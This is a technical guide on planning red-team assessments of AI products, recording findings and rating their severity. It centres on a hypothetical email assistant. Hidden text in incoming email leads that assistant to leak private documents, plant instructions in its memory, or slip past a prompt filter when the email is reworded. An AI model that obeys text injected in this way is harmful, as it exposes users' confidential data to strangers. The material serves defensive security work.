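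Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) choose their own trigger points for lighter evaluations, rather than following fixed intervals, and justify their choices. Trigger points may be based on time, development stage, computing power, who can use the model, or what the model can do and access. Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment before release and repeat it under specified conditions. Their reports should state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. Product teams could similarly end each exercise report with a list of changes that would make its results out of date.

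The code treats model behaviour and model security separately. It lists red teaming as one of several methods for evaluating behaviour, and requires signatories' safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Its security commitment covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the checks on those protections as regular independent reviews, frequent red teaming and bug bounties. The summary gives no number for "regular" or "frequent". A signatory could do all of this without testing whether a customer's email assistant leaks documents.

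### A sample year

Suppose the provider of the email assistant also runs three internal assistants, which search company documents but can't send anything outside, and ten minor uses, such as translation and meeting notes. The staff days below are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

| Layer | Email assistant | Three internal assistants | Ten minor uses | Total staff days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
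| Automated tests | Every change: 24 days | Every change: 18 days | Every change, with a shared test set: 10 days | 52 |
| Scheduled attack runs | Weekly: 26 days | Monthly: 18 days | Every six months: 10 days | 54 |
| Joint exercises | February and August: 40 days | One each in April, June and October: 36 days | One shared session in July: 6 days | 82 |
| Independent assessment | November: 10 days | One assistant each year, in May: 5 days | None | 15 |
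| Reserve for triggers | 20 days | 8 days | 2 days | 30 |
| Total | 120 days | 85 days | 28 days | 233 |

The figures assume that reading the results of each attack run takes one person half a day. A joint exercise takes 20 staff days for the email assistant and 12 for an internal assistant, including preparation. For independent assessments, the table includes only the provider's own staff time, not the outside testers' fees. The total, which excludes repairs, is slightly more than one full-time job, spread over several people. About half of it goes to the email assistant.

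March and September have no exercises, so that the engineers have time to work on what the email assistant's exercises found. The reserve covers events like the new calendar tool. Without it, the provider would have to cancel something else for every trigger, and people would soon find reasons why a change didn't count as one. A minor use that gains a tool or access to private files should move to a stricter column immediately, even if it has already been tested that year.

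The weekly attack run on the email assistant is as frequent as FedRAMP advises for Class D resources likely to drift, though certified providers would also have to check the servers and everything else in the service. FedRAMP gives no data to support its intervals, and the ones in this example are also judgements. After a year, the provider will have better evidence of its own. If the weekly runs find nothing for six months while every joint exercise finds something serious, the provider should probably spend less time on the runs or change the attacks they use.

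### What if the tests find more than anyone can fix?

Engineers often object that frequent testing only makes the list of unfixed problems longer, and they can be right when repair time is limited. If the sample year produces 40 findings and each takes five staff days to repair and retest, the repairs need 200 staff days. With 150 available, the engineers close 30 findings and leave 10 open. If the provider doubles the number of joint exercises, it might find 60 weaknesses but use up 20 days of the engineers' repair time. They would then close 26 findings, four fewer than before, and leave 34 open. This is a realistic worry because repair backlogs are common in ordinary software security too.

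But the extra weaknesses existed before anyone tested for them, and an attacker could have found them first. Once the provider knows about a weakness, it can often limit the damage long before the full repair is ready, for example by switching off the calendar tool the same afternoon or writing an alert for events that invite outside guests. So a longer list of open findings is a poor reason to stop looking, as long as someone takes these quick steps.

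The frequency of assessments should depend on both the risk and the capacity for repair, and some layers of assessment are easier to cut than others. The automated tests at every change should stay, because they mostly stop old problems from returning, and cutting them would create more repair work. Attack runs can concentrate on fewer routes when the results start to repeat. Joint exercises on the internal assistants can wait a few months. For the email assistant, a second exercise on the same path as Finding 14 would be a waste until the approval step is ready, so the red team could spend August on calendar invitations instead.

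Repair capacity alone shouldn't determine the schedule, because the teams that fix the least would then also test the least. The provider needs a minimum assessment frequency for each product, based on the harm the product could do. A useful FedRAMP rule requires providers to treat failures in their own detection and response processes as vulnerabilities. A provider that followed this rule would record a missed attack run as a problem to fix. If the engineers can't keep up with even the minimum schedule for the email assistant, the provider can restrict what the assistant can do, for example by turning off outside mail until the most serious repairs are finished.

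## What should the findings register record, and when are two findings the same?

The email assistant provider's findings register has one entry for each weakness, with the successful attack prompts listed under it as evidence. One overnight attack run can produce hundreds of these prompts. If the engineers received each one as a separate task, they would spend months closing tickets that all need the same change.

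### The fields of an entry

Several people use the same register entry for different purposes. The owner wants to know what to change and by when. The blue team needs log entries to build an alert from, and a tester who has never met the person who found the attack may have to repeat it six months later. Eleven fields cover most of these needs.

| Field | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Staff can refer to the weakness in emails, code and alerts without describing the attack; nobody reuses a number |
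| Affected system | Engineers need the product and version, and teams with similar products can check their own |
| Cause | The owner has to know what to change, and the cause helps to settle whether a new report is a duplicate |
| Technique | The red team can see which attacks it has tried and vary them at the retest |
| Impact | The risk owner needs to know what an attacker would gain |
| Severity | The deadline depends on it, so the entry also needs the reasoning behind the rating |
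| Owner | One named person answers for the repair; in a team, everyone can assume that a colleague has the job |
| Dates | The provider can't work out how long repairs take without the dates of discovery, confirmation, deadline, mitigation and closure |
| Status | Anyone can see what has to happen next |
| Detection rule | An analyst who receives the alert can open the finding, and the owner can check that the rule still runs |
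| Retest result | The person closing the finding needs evidence that the fix works |

The cause takes the most thought. Security teams often choose it from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types that lists prompt injection as CWE-1427. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform where developers keep code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a task or bug report). The same label fits Finding 14, but it describes only the model's part in the problem. The entry also has to name the assistant's permissions, because the provider can change those.

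A language model could help fill in this field by shortening the list of candidates for a person to choose from, but it may not choose the exact type reliably. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the main public list of software vulnerabilities, held an online forum in July on AI-assisted discovery of flaws. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University said there that models recognise vulnerable code better than they name its exact CWE type. They may pick the wrong type within the right family of weaknesses. Okeke acknowledged that the data may contain mislabelled examples, so the models could be somewhat better than the results suggest.

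Different readers also want different labels. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of AI failures run by a US non-profit, used to map every record to its own classification. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, it now offers a library of classifications over the same evidence, because security teams think in severity scores and policy teams in regulatory categories. The email assistant's provider can do the same on a small scale by adding an optional CWE number or MITRE ATLAS technique to an entry.

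### Evidence that lets someone repeat the attack

An AI finding needs a fuller record of the conditions than an ordinary software flaw, which an engineer can often reproduce from the version number and a list of steps. Unexpected model behaviour is harder to replicate, as Grzelak and colleagues point out. An engineer who tries Finding 14's email twice has a 49% chance of seeing it fail both times, and might then close the finding as a mistake.

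The register should record the supplier's exact name for the model version, with a date if the supplier gives one. The system prompt needs its own version number because the provider may edit it several times between model updates.

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. The best known is temperature. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a higher one it picks less likely tokens more often. An attack that works 30% of the time at one temperature may work much less often at another. If the supplier hides these settings, the entry should list them as unknown, so nobody assumes the defaults have stayed the same.

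The entry should also list each tool, with its description and limits, and the test account's permissions. A tester who repeats Finding 14 from an account without access to private files will see no leak, whatever the model does.

Testers can easily forget to record the passages that document search retrieved for the model. They should save the text of each passage, in the order the model received them, because a list of file names won't reproduce the prompt. The same search may return different passages next month if someone has added a file or changed the ranking.

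The full transcript includes every tool call and its result, because the visible conversation may look normal even when the attack succeeds. The entry also needs the number of successes and the number of attempts. "It works" could mean one success in 200 attempts, and a 30% success rate is better evidence when it comes from 40 attempts than from ten.

AVID's *Database* classifies reports by their evidence. An "issue" rests on one sample or a handful, and an "advisory" rests on a qualitative look at several incidents. A "measurement" has data and a metric, and a "detection" is a measurement that passes some threshold or statistical test. With 12 successes in 40 attempts, Finding 14 is at least a measurement.

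Reports from outsiders rarely contain all this. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, which can matter for local laws. The channel matters because people can reach Anthropic's Claude, for example, through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the systems' forms collected only the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box.

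A longer form can collect more detail, but people may abandon it. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the MITRE ATLAS form. Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard flaw report in 2025, and FLARE-AI is a working system based on that idea. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The answers to a few early questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm, determine which other fields appear. The system produces a machine-readable file, so a reporter can send one report to several developers and databases. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers who filed real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the system speeds up triage, the sorting and checking of reports.

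The provider can make its own intake form even shorter. A customer who notices a leak can't know the system prompt's version, but the provider can look it up from the time and the account. A script can copy the configuration into the entry, so the reporter only has to explain what happened. The form should also ask whether the reporter has told anyone else or plans to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first, but only two of the 12 forms collected it.

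### From report to closure

Most findings go through seven statuses in this order:

reported → confirmed → evaluated → assigned → mitigated → retested → closed

Some findings don't follow this path. A duplicate is closed early, a finding that fails its retest goes back to the owner, and the company may accept a weakness that it won't fix. The register software should restrict who can make each status change.

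| Move | Who may make it | What the entry needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to confirmed | A red team member other than the reporter | A successful repeat of the attack and a search for duplicates |
| Reported to closed | The same person | A reason, such as a duplicate's number or the failed attempts to repeat the attack |
| Confirmed to evaluated | The exercise lead, with the model specialist | A severity rating and the reasoning behind it |
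| Evaluated to assigned | The exercise lead | A named owner who has agreed, and a deadline |
| Assigned to mitigated | The owner | A description of the change and the date it went live |
| Mitigated to retested | The red team | Attempts and successes for the original attack and its variants |
| Retested to closed | The exercise lead | A passed retest |
| Retested to assigned | The exercise lead | The attack that still works |
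| Evaluated, assigned or retested to accepted | The risk owner only | A written reason and a review date |
| Closed or accepted to reopened | Anyone on either team, or an automated test | New evidence; the lead then evaluates the finding again |

The owner of a finding can't close it, because someone facing a deadline has a reason to believe that the fix works. Reopening is deliberately easy. If the automated tests show that Finding 14's email works again after a model update, the status should change without a meeting. The register should keep every earlier status with its date and the name of the person who changed it. Otherwise, a finding that has failed three retests will look the same as one that has failed none.

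A person needs to confirm each finding because polished reports now take little effort to produce. Participants in the CVE Program forum described triage as their main bottleneck. AI tools had sharply increased the number of reports, which included duplicates, false alarms and references to files that didn't exist in the project. Some organisations found a flaw themselves and then received a report of it from an outsider months later. Most of these reports were about ordinary software, but a provider that accepts outside reports about its AI products should expect similar ones. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, is developing a tool that checks whether the files named in a report exist before a maintainer spends time on it. For the email assistant, a script could check whether the tools and settings named in a report match those in the real product.

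The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets comparable conditions for AI companies that want to assign CVE IDs to flaws they discover in other people's software. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each flaw and check for duplicates.

### When are two findings the same?

Suppose an attack on the email assistant, run a week after the exercise, produces 200 successful prompts. The testers could sort them in four ways.

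| Group by | Number of groups | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 74 sets of near-identical texts | Engineers receive 74 tasks, and an attacker's next rewording creates another |
| Technique, such as hidden text or a message posing as a colleague's | 5 | The red team can compare methods, but hidden text alone exposes three weaknesses, so no single repair closes its group |
| Broad cause | 2: the model obeys text it should treat as data; the search service has a faulty permission check | The model group stays open for as long as the product uses a language model |
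| Required fix | 3 | Each group can have an owner and pass or fail a retest |

Grouping by the required fix gives three findings:

- Finding 14 (150 prompts): the assistant sends a private document outside the company. The provider has to restrict searching and sending while the assistant handles a stranger's message.
- Finding 15 (38 prompts): an email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. The provider has to keep outsiders' text out of the memory.
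- Finding 16 (21 prompts): the assistant opens a document that the employee has no right to see. The provider has to correct an ordinary permission check in the search service.

These add up to 209 because nine prompts expose two weaknesses each. They make the assistant open a forbidden document and then send it outside, so they count as evidence for both Finding 14 and Finding 16. Fixing the permission check would not stop the assistant from sending out documents the employee is allowed to read.

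The public list of software flaws uses much the same test. Authorised organisations assign each entry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), flaws get different numbers if they are "independently fixable", roughly meaning that someone could fix one without fixing the other. A flaw that exists only when two conditions occur together gets one number. That supports keeping Finding 14 as a single finding, even though the leak requires both a model that obeys the hidden text and an assistant with permission to search and send.

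The CVE Program's rules also cover detection methods that are imperfect by nature, such as filters. Getting past one normally doesn't count as a new vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. By the same reasoning, when a reworded email gets past the assistant's prompt filter, the red team should attach it to Finding 14 as a variant.

One finding can also cover several products. Under the CVE rules, products that contain the same vulnerable code share one number. If the provider's three internal assistants use the same search service, Finding 16 needs one entry that lists four affected products. Finding 14 doesn't apply to the internal assistants, even if they run on the same model, because they can't send anything outside.

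A weakness of this method is that the answer depends on which fix the owner chooses, and nobody may know that at the time of the report. For example, calendar invitations could carry a document to an outside guest. If the owner of Finding 14 adds an approval step for outgoing mail, the calendar route needs a separate change and should be a separate finding. If the owner instead stops the assistant from searching private files whenever it reads a stranger's email, that one change blocks both routes, so they are the same finding.

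Under the CVE rules, organisations that can't decide whether two issues can be fixed independently should assign them one number. This keeps the list short, but in a findings register, wrongly merging two weaknesses is more dangerous than recording one weakness twice. Duplicate entries waste some time, whereas the owner of a merged entry may fix the first weakness and close the entry without fixing the second. Merging when in doubt is therefore safe only if the retest covers every kind of attack attached to the entry, including at least one attack through each route.

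Teams can correct either mistake later. CVE organisations that merge two published entries must reject the redundant number and explain why. They can also split an entry and assign new numbers. The provider should likewise leave a pointer at the old number, because alerts and test scripts may still contain it. If a fix proves incomplete, the CVE rules allow either the old number or a new one. A workable policy is to reopen the old finding if the same route works again, and to open a new, linked finding if the attack needs a different repair.

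Software can suggest duplicates, preferably by comparing the assistant's tool calls. An email in French and one in encoded text may have no words in common, yet both may lead the assistant to search for a private file and then send it to a stranger. A person should make the final decision, since different faults can result in the same calls.

The rule for counting findings affects how productive each team looks. A red team that reports 74 findings seems busier than one that reports three, while engineers judged on open findings would prefer two. The provider should write down its rule before the year starts and report successful prompts separately, so that a change in counting isn't mistaken for a change in security.

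### How public databases record AI flaws

AVID calls a single occurrence a report and a recurring failure a vulnerability. In an example from its older documentation, one vulnerability covers gender bias in the language model BERT, supported by two reports that measured the bias in different settings. A vulnerability relates to its reports much as a finding relates to its attack texts.

Majumdar writes that AVID added 277 reports in its 2026 relaunch but has for now stopped adding vulnerabilities, the upper level, because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The reports therefore correspond to the tests that produced them. For instance, 15 cover the same version of one model, Kimi K2, each for a different way of encoding an injected text, from Morse code to Braille. Dozens of others describe jailbreaks, mostly with one report per tactic. This is reasonable for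 a library of evidence, but an engineer couldn't use the number of reports to estimate the number of repairs.

AI flaws can in principle receive CVE numbers, and the CVE rules forbid organisations to assign or refuse one solely because a product uses AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether the flaw belongs to the model or to the product around it. The CVE Program's working group on AI told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models. NVIDIA similarly argues that when attackers copy a model by querying it, the model is working normally and the weakness lies in the application's access controls and the detail of its output. This position is convenient for NVIDIA, which publishes models itself, but the argument fits Finding 14 well. It is weaker for a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, because changing one application would leave the others exposed.

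Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. The provider could use these categories as labels for routing findings to different teams, since Finding 16 should go to the search engineers and Finding 14 to the people who set the assistant's permissions.

Finding 14 might never get a public number. OpenAI (2025) can assign CVE numbers for its own products but generally doesn't for flaws on its servers, and it excludes jailbreaks. It does number flaws in software it distributes, including those that users have to act on. Numbering matters for the GitLab flaw because many customers run GitLab on their own servers and need to know which versions to replace. The email assistant runs only on the provider's servers, so the provider can fix it without telling anyone.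 The CVE rules allow numbers for hosted services, and advise organisations to disclose and number any flaw that could cause significant harm. But they leave room for judgement, and a provider with a policy like OpenAI's could keep Finding 14 private. A low number of public records is therefore weak evidence that hosted AI products have few flaws.

### Risk registers and plans of action

A findings register is separate from the risk register that many companies already have. A risk register lists things that might go wrong for the business, usually with a likelihood, an impact and a planned response. A finding is a specific weakness that someone has demonstrated, recorded with evidence and a test for whether it is gone. The risk "customers' confidential documents leak through an AI product", for example, covers Findings 14 and 16 as well as flaws that nobody has discovered yet, so it remains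 after both findings close. If the risk owner accepts a finding, the remaining danger should also appear in the risk register, where senior managers will see it.

The US government's plan of action and milestones, or POA&M, is closer to the findings register. Federal agencies use it to list known security weaknesses, the work and resources each one requires, and the dates for intermediate steps and completion. It has more detail on the planned repair than a typical findings register and less on how to repeat an attack. A provider that needs such a plan for a government customer can take most of it from the register and add the milestones and resources, but should leave out the attack texts.

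The White House budget office, which set out the format in 2001, told agencies not to overwrite the original completion date and to record changes to milestones separately. The findings register should follow the same rule. If an owner can replace a March deadline with a June one, a repair finished in June will appear to be on time.

### Who may read the register

A complete register contains working attacks on products that the provider hasn't fixed yet. Longpre and colleagues warn that pooling reports of unpatched flaws creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces the danger by letting reporters create and download a report without storing it on a server. The provider must store the attacks for retests, so it should split each entry into two parts.

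Support staff and managers can see a summary with the identifier, affected product, severity, owner, deadline and status. Only the red team, the blue team, the owner and the few engineers working on the repair can open the attack texts, transcripts and logs. Similarly, the GitLab record's description is public, but the links to the original issue and the technical report require permission. The register software should log every time someone opens the restricted part, and the exercise lead should remove people's access when their work on a finding ends.

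Transcripts may also contain personal or confidential data. In an exercise, the planted document avoids most of this problem, but when a customer reports a leak, the file may be real, and the register would then hold a second copy of it. The person who confirms the finding should repeat the attack with a fake document, keep that transcript and delete the customer's file once no investigation needs it. Some evidence shouldn't enter the register at all. Testing an image generator, for example, may produce sexual images of children, which can be illegal even to possess. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

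Storing attack texts in the register is also dangerous if an AI assistant can read them. Many companies keep their findings in an issue tracker, and some let an assistant search it or summarise the open tickets. Finding 14's hidden text would then become part of the assistant's input, and the assistant might follow the instructions in it. The GitLab flaw exposed private issues, and a company using GitLab might well keep its register there. The safest arrangement is to store attack texts in a separate encrypted file store that no assistant can read, and to put only a link in the entry.

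### The full entry for Finding 14

A week after the exercise, on 17 February 2026, the entry for Finding 14 is as follows. The restricted part begins at "Model".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Finding 14 |
| Title | Hidden text in an incoming email makes the assistant send a private document outside the company |
| Affected system | Email assistant, live version of 10 February 2026; internal assistants unaffected because they can't send outside mail |
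| Cause | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data, and the assistant may search private files and send outside mail while it handles a stranger's message |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection through hidden text in an email |
| Labels | CWE-1427; MITRE ATLAS, indirect prompt injection |
| Impact | A stranger obtains a private document that the employee can read; the employee sees a normal summary |
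| Severity | High |
| Owner | Engineering manager for the assistant's tools, by name |
| Dates | Found 10 February; confirmed 11 February; deadline 13 March; no mitigation or closure date yet |
| Status | Assigned |
| Detection rule | None yet; the logs contain all 40 attempts, but no alert fired |
| Retest result | None yet; the retest will repeat the original email 40 times and add variants from the attack run |
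| Related findings | 15 (instructions planted in memory) and 16 (faulty permission check in document search) |
| Outside knowledge | No outside report, no known publication and no CVE number |
| Model | Supplier's fixed version of 15 January 2026 |
| System prompt | Version 37 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; other settings at the supplier's defaults, which the supplier doesn't publish |
| Tools and permissions | Read mail, search documents and send mail to any address without approval; test account with an ordinary employee's rights |
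| Retrieved content | Links to the email, the planted document and the exact passages that the model received |
| Attempts and successes | 12 successes in 40 attempts, each in a fresh session with an empty memory |
| Transcripts and logs | Links to all 40 transcripts, the matching log entries and the logs of ordinary tasks |
| Variants | 150 other successful prompts from the attack run of 16 February |
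| Changes tried | Approval step for outside mail, during the exercise; link to the results |
| Access | Summary: product, support and security staff. Restricted part: red team, blue team, owner and two engineers |

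## How severe is a finding when the attack works only some of the time?

Finding 14 has a severity rating of "High" in the register. Engineers use the rating to decide which finding to work on first, and it determines the repair deadline. It only has to be precise enough for both purposes. A scale that rated every finding "Critical" wouldn't help engineers choose, and if two careful people often reached different ratings, people would keep disputing the deadlines.

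With most software flaws, an attack that has worked once will work again. Finding 14's email failed in 28 of 40 attempts, so an engineer might reasonably ask for a lower rating. Whether the rating should be lower depends mostly on how many attempts an attacker gets.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

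1 − (1 − p)^k

For Finding 14, the best estimate of p is 12/40, or 0.3. Five attempts all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so an attacker who sends five emails has an 83% chance of getting the document.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

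An email costs almost nothing to send. If a model update cut the success rate from 30% to 3%, the test report would show a tenfold improvement, but an attacker who sent 100 emails would still have a 95% chance that at least one would work.

The 30% estimate is uncertain. For 12 successes in 40 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 18% to 45%, so the chance of a leak within five attempts could be anywhere from 63% to 95%. Three successes in ten attempts would give the same estimate but a wider interval, from 11% to 60%. Both intervals account only for chance variation between attempts with this email, this test account and this configuration.

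Real attempts may not be independent. The red team cleared the assistant's memory before each attempt, but an attacker's five emails could arrive on the same morning, and the model could read them together when it writes a summary. Mailboxes may also differ. In an extreme case, the attack might always work on three employees in ten, perhaps because they get little other mail, and never on the other seven. The average success rate is still 30%, but five emails to one randomly chosen employee would also have only a 30% chance of success, because repeating the attack on the same person wouldn't change the result. Sending one email to each of five randomly chosen employees would bring the chance of at least one success back to about 83%.

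An attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts. Suppose the attacker sends five emails and learns enough from each failure to raise the next email's chance of success by ten percentage points, from 30% for the first to 70% for the fifth. The chance that all five fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 2.5%, so the attacker succeeds 97.5% of the time. An attacker could also buy a subscription to the assistant and rehearse on a private account, which would leave no failed attempts in the victim's logs. The overnight attack run found 150 other prompts that exploit the same weakness, so the attacker would have many variants to try.

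The success rate matters most when something limits the number of attempts. If the blue team could reliably block an attacker after three emails, an attack that works 30% of the time per email would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 14% for an attack that works 5% of the time. But the attack in Finding 14 triggers no alert yet, and a blocked attacker can open a new email account, so for now the engineer's 28 failures are a weak reason to lower the rating.

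### What CVSS does with repeated attempts

Most security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, published the current standard, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. Its base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the vulnerable system and in any others it reaches. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium.

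Most of the base metrics are easy to fill in for Finding 14. The attacker works over the internet and needs no account. The employee only has to ask for a summary, which counts as "passive" interaction. The attacker can choose a sensitive document, so the loss of confidentiality is high.

The success rate is harder to fit into the score. Attack Complexity covers the security measures an attacker has to get around, and FIRST explicitly excludes the number of attempts from it. Repeated attempts count only under Attack Requirements, which is either "none" or "present". One of FIRST's examples of "present" is a race condition, where the attack depends on lucky timing and may take several attempts. Finding 14 looks similar, because the attack depends partly on which tokens the software happens to pick. Its base score is 6.0 (Medium) with "present" and 7.1 (High) with "none".

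One yes-or-no choice moves the finding into a different severity band, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that works 30% of the time from one that works once in a thousand attempts. Raters also have to decide whether training a model to resist injected instructions counts as a security measure. If it does, Attack Complexity might also be high.

A good defence of CVSS against some of this criticism is that the mistake lies in setting deadlines from the base score alone. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as a reasonable worst case, which each organisation should then adjust for known threats and its own defences. In one of the guide's examples, a flaw starts at 9.3, falls to 8.7 behind a firewall, and to 7.7 when an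 intrusion prevention system also has a tested signature for the attack. Without threat information, the score assumes that attackers have a working exploit, although by the guide's figures only 3% to 5% of CVE entries have a known one.

Leaving the number of attempts out of the severity score also makes sense. If each failed test lowered the score, a product could look safer just because the attacker was unlucky, even though an attacker who can retry without penalty can keep going until the attack works.

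FIRST expects the vendor to publish the CVSS base score and the customer to adjust it, but this division of labour doesn't suit a hosted AI product. The email assistant's customers can't see its system prompt, its tool settings or the filters around the model, so the provider would have to do both jobs. The adjustments also don't include a scale for success rates. CVSS remains useful for Finding 16, the ordinary permission fault in document search, and as a common language with customers, but it is too coarse to be the only way of ranking prompt injections.

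### Scoring what the agent can do

OWASP has built a score for agents on top of CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, to March 2026. The method takes the CVSS version 4.0 base score and closes part of the gap between it and 10, depending on what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

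AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up the scores for ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the exploit, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

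The following values for Finding 14 are one reasonable reading of OWASP's definitions.

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The assistant sends mail without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and send, but has only three tools |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in the prompt directly drives its tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts on mail and documents, but no wider signals |
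| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email can produce different actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show each tool call but not why the model made it |
| Persistence | 0 | The attack works with an empty memory |
| Changing identity | 0 | The assistant always acts with its user's permissions |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own tools or system prompt |

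The factors add up to 4.5. OWASP's ten worked examples all set Attack Requirements to "none", which gives Finding 14 a base score of 7.1. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.3, so the final score is 8.4, which is High. Starting from 6.0 instead would give 7.7, also High, so the awkward yes-or-no choice on Attack Requirements matters less here. Reviewers could also disagree about several factors without changing the band, because the sum would have to reach 7 before the finding became Critical.

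The formula doesn't include a measured success rate. The nearest factor is non-determinism, which adds to the score when behaviour varies. A deterministic version of the assistant that leaked the document in all 40 attempts would therefore score 8.1, slightly less than the real one, which leaked it in 12 of 40. The more reliable leak should score higher, but the error wouldn't change a deadline because OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a band.

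The mitigation factor is a bigger problem. A mitigation counts as partial even if nobody has tested it against realistic attacks. If the provider added an untested prompt filter, Finding 14 would drop from 8.4 (High) to 6.9 (Medium). With strong mitigation, no finding can score above 6.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments.

Scores also bunch together at the high end. The CVSS base scores in OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4, but after the uplift seven are Critical and three are High. High scores are expected because the examples illustrate serious risks, but a provider whose own findings were all rated High or Critical would need another way to decide what to fix first.

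### Why permissions can matter more than the success rate

AIVSS directs attention to the agent's tools and autonomy, and for Finding 14 these matter more than the exact success rate. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees and each asks the assistant for a summary. At a 30% success rate, 300 documents leave the companies on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If retraining the model halves the rate, about 150 documents still leak. If the provider removes the assistant's permission to send outside mail, no documents leave by email, even if the model follows the hidden text every time.

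Data access has a similar effect. An assistant that can search only the employee's published brochures has little to leak at any success rate. But an agent that can make payments could be dangerous at a 2% success rate, because 1,000 emails would produce about 20 false payments. One of the internal assistants might obey hidden text 90% of the time but deserve a lower rating than Finding 14, since it can't send anything outside.

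OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent, rather than patch the underlying flaw, when the uplift is much larger than the base score. The advice is sound, but the test misses Finding 14, which has an uplift of only 1.3 on a base score of 7.1. The base score is high because the assistant can search private files and send them out, so CVSS has already counted much of the harm these permissions allow.

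### Rating the consequences

Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its existing severity guide, or "bug bar", so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports on the same terms. In the current version, which requires no arithmetic, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without any user interaction. If the attack requires the user to do something, even a single click, it is Important, the next level down.

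Finding 14 is close to the line between Important and Critical. The employee has to ask for a summary, so on a strict reading it is Important. If the provider made the assistant summarise new mail automatically every morning, the same email would be Critical. The distinction is sensible, since an attacker can't control what employees do. But asking an email assistant for a summary is such an ordinary request that a reviewer could fairly argue for Critical already.

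Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation when it rates a report, but doesn't explain how much a low success rate should count. It is stricter about attacks that infer a model's training data, which qualify only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence in the result. Its table for prompt injection doesn't distinguish between leaking one document and leaking a million, and it gives no severity rating to harmful content such as hate speech. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, which fits the view that a prompt shouldn't contain secrets.

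FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) separates questions that the other methods combine. A cloud provider must decide whether a weakness can be reached from the internet, whether someone is likely to exploit it, and how much harm an attack would do to the government agencies that use the service.

A weakness is internet-reachable if material from the public internet could trigger it, even when the vulnerable component isn't connected to the internet. This is broader than the question of public exposure in a directive from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, according to a FedRAMP notice quoted by the security firm Coalfire. A weakness that a stranger's email can trigger clearly qualifies. It stops qualifying if the provider intercepts the harmful material before the vulnerable component processes it. Interception works for many conventional flaws, but a prompt filter shouldn't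 count if an attacker can get past it by rewording the email.

FedRAMP (2026) calls a weakness likely exploitable if the provider has not fully mitigated it, a likely attacker can reach it, and an attacker who knows about it would probably cause harm. "Likely" means only "a reasonable degree of probability based on context". One email with a 30% chance of success might not meet that standard, but five such emails, with an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, surely do. FedRAMP also requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't.

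The harm gets an N-rating:

| Rating | Expected effect on agencies |
|---|---|
| N0 | Almost certainly none |
| N1 | Minimal, such as slower performance |
| N2 | Narrow, such as a leak of a very small amount and type of data |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency, such as a leak of large amounts or many types of data |
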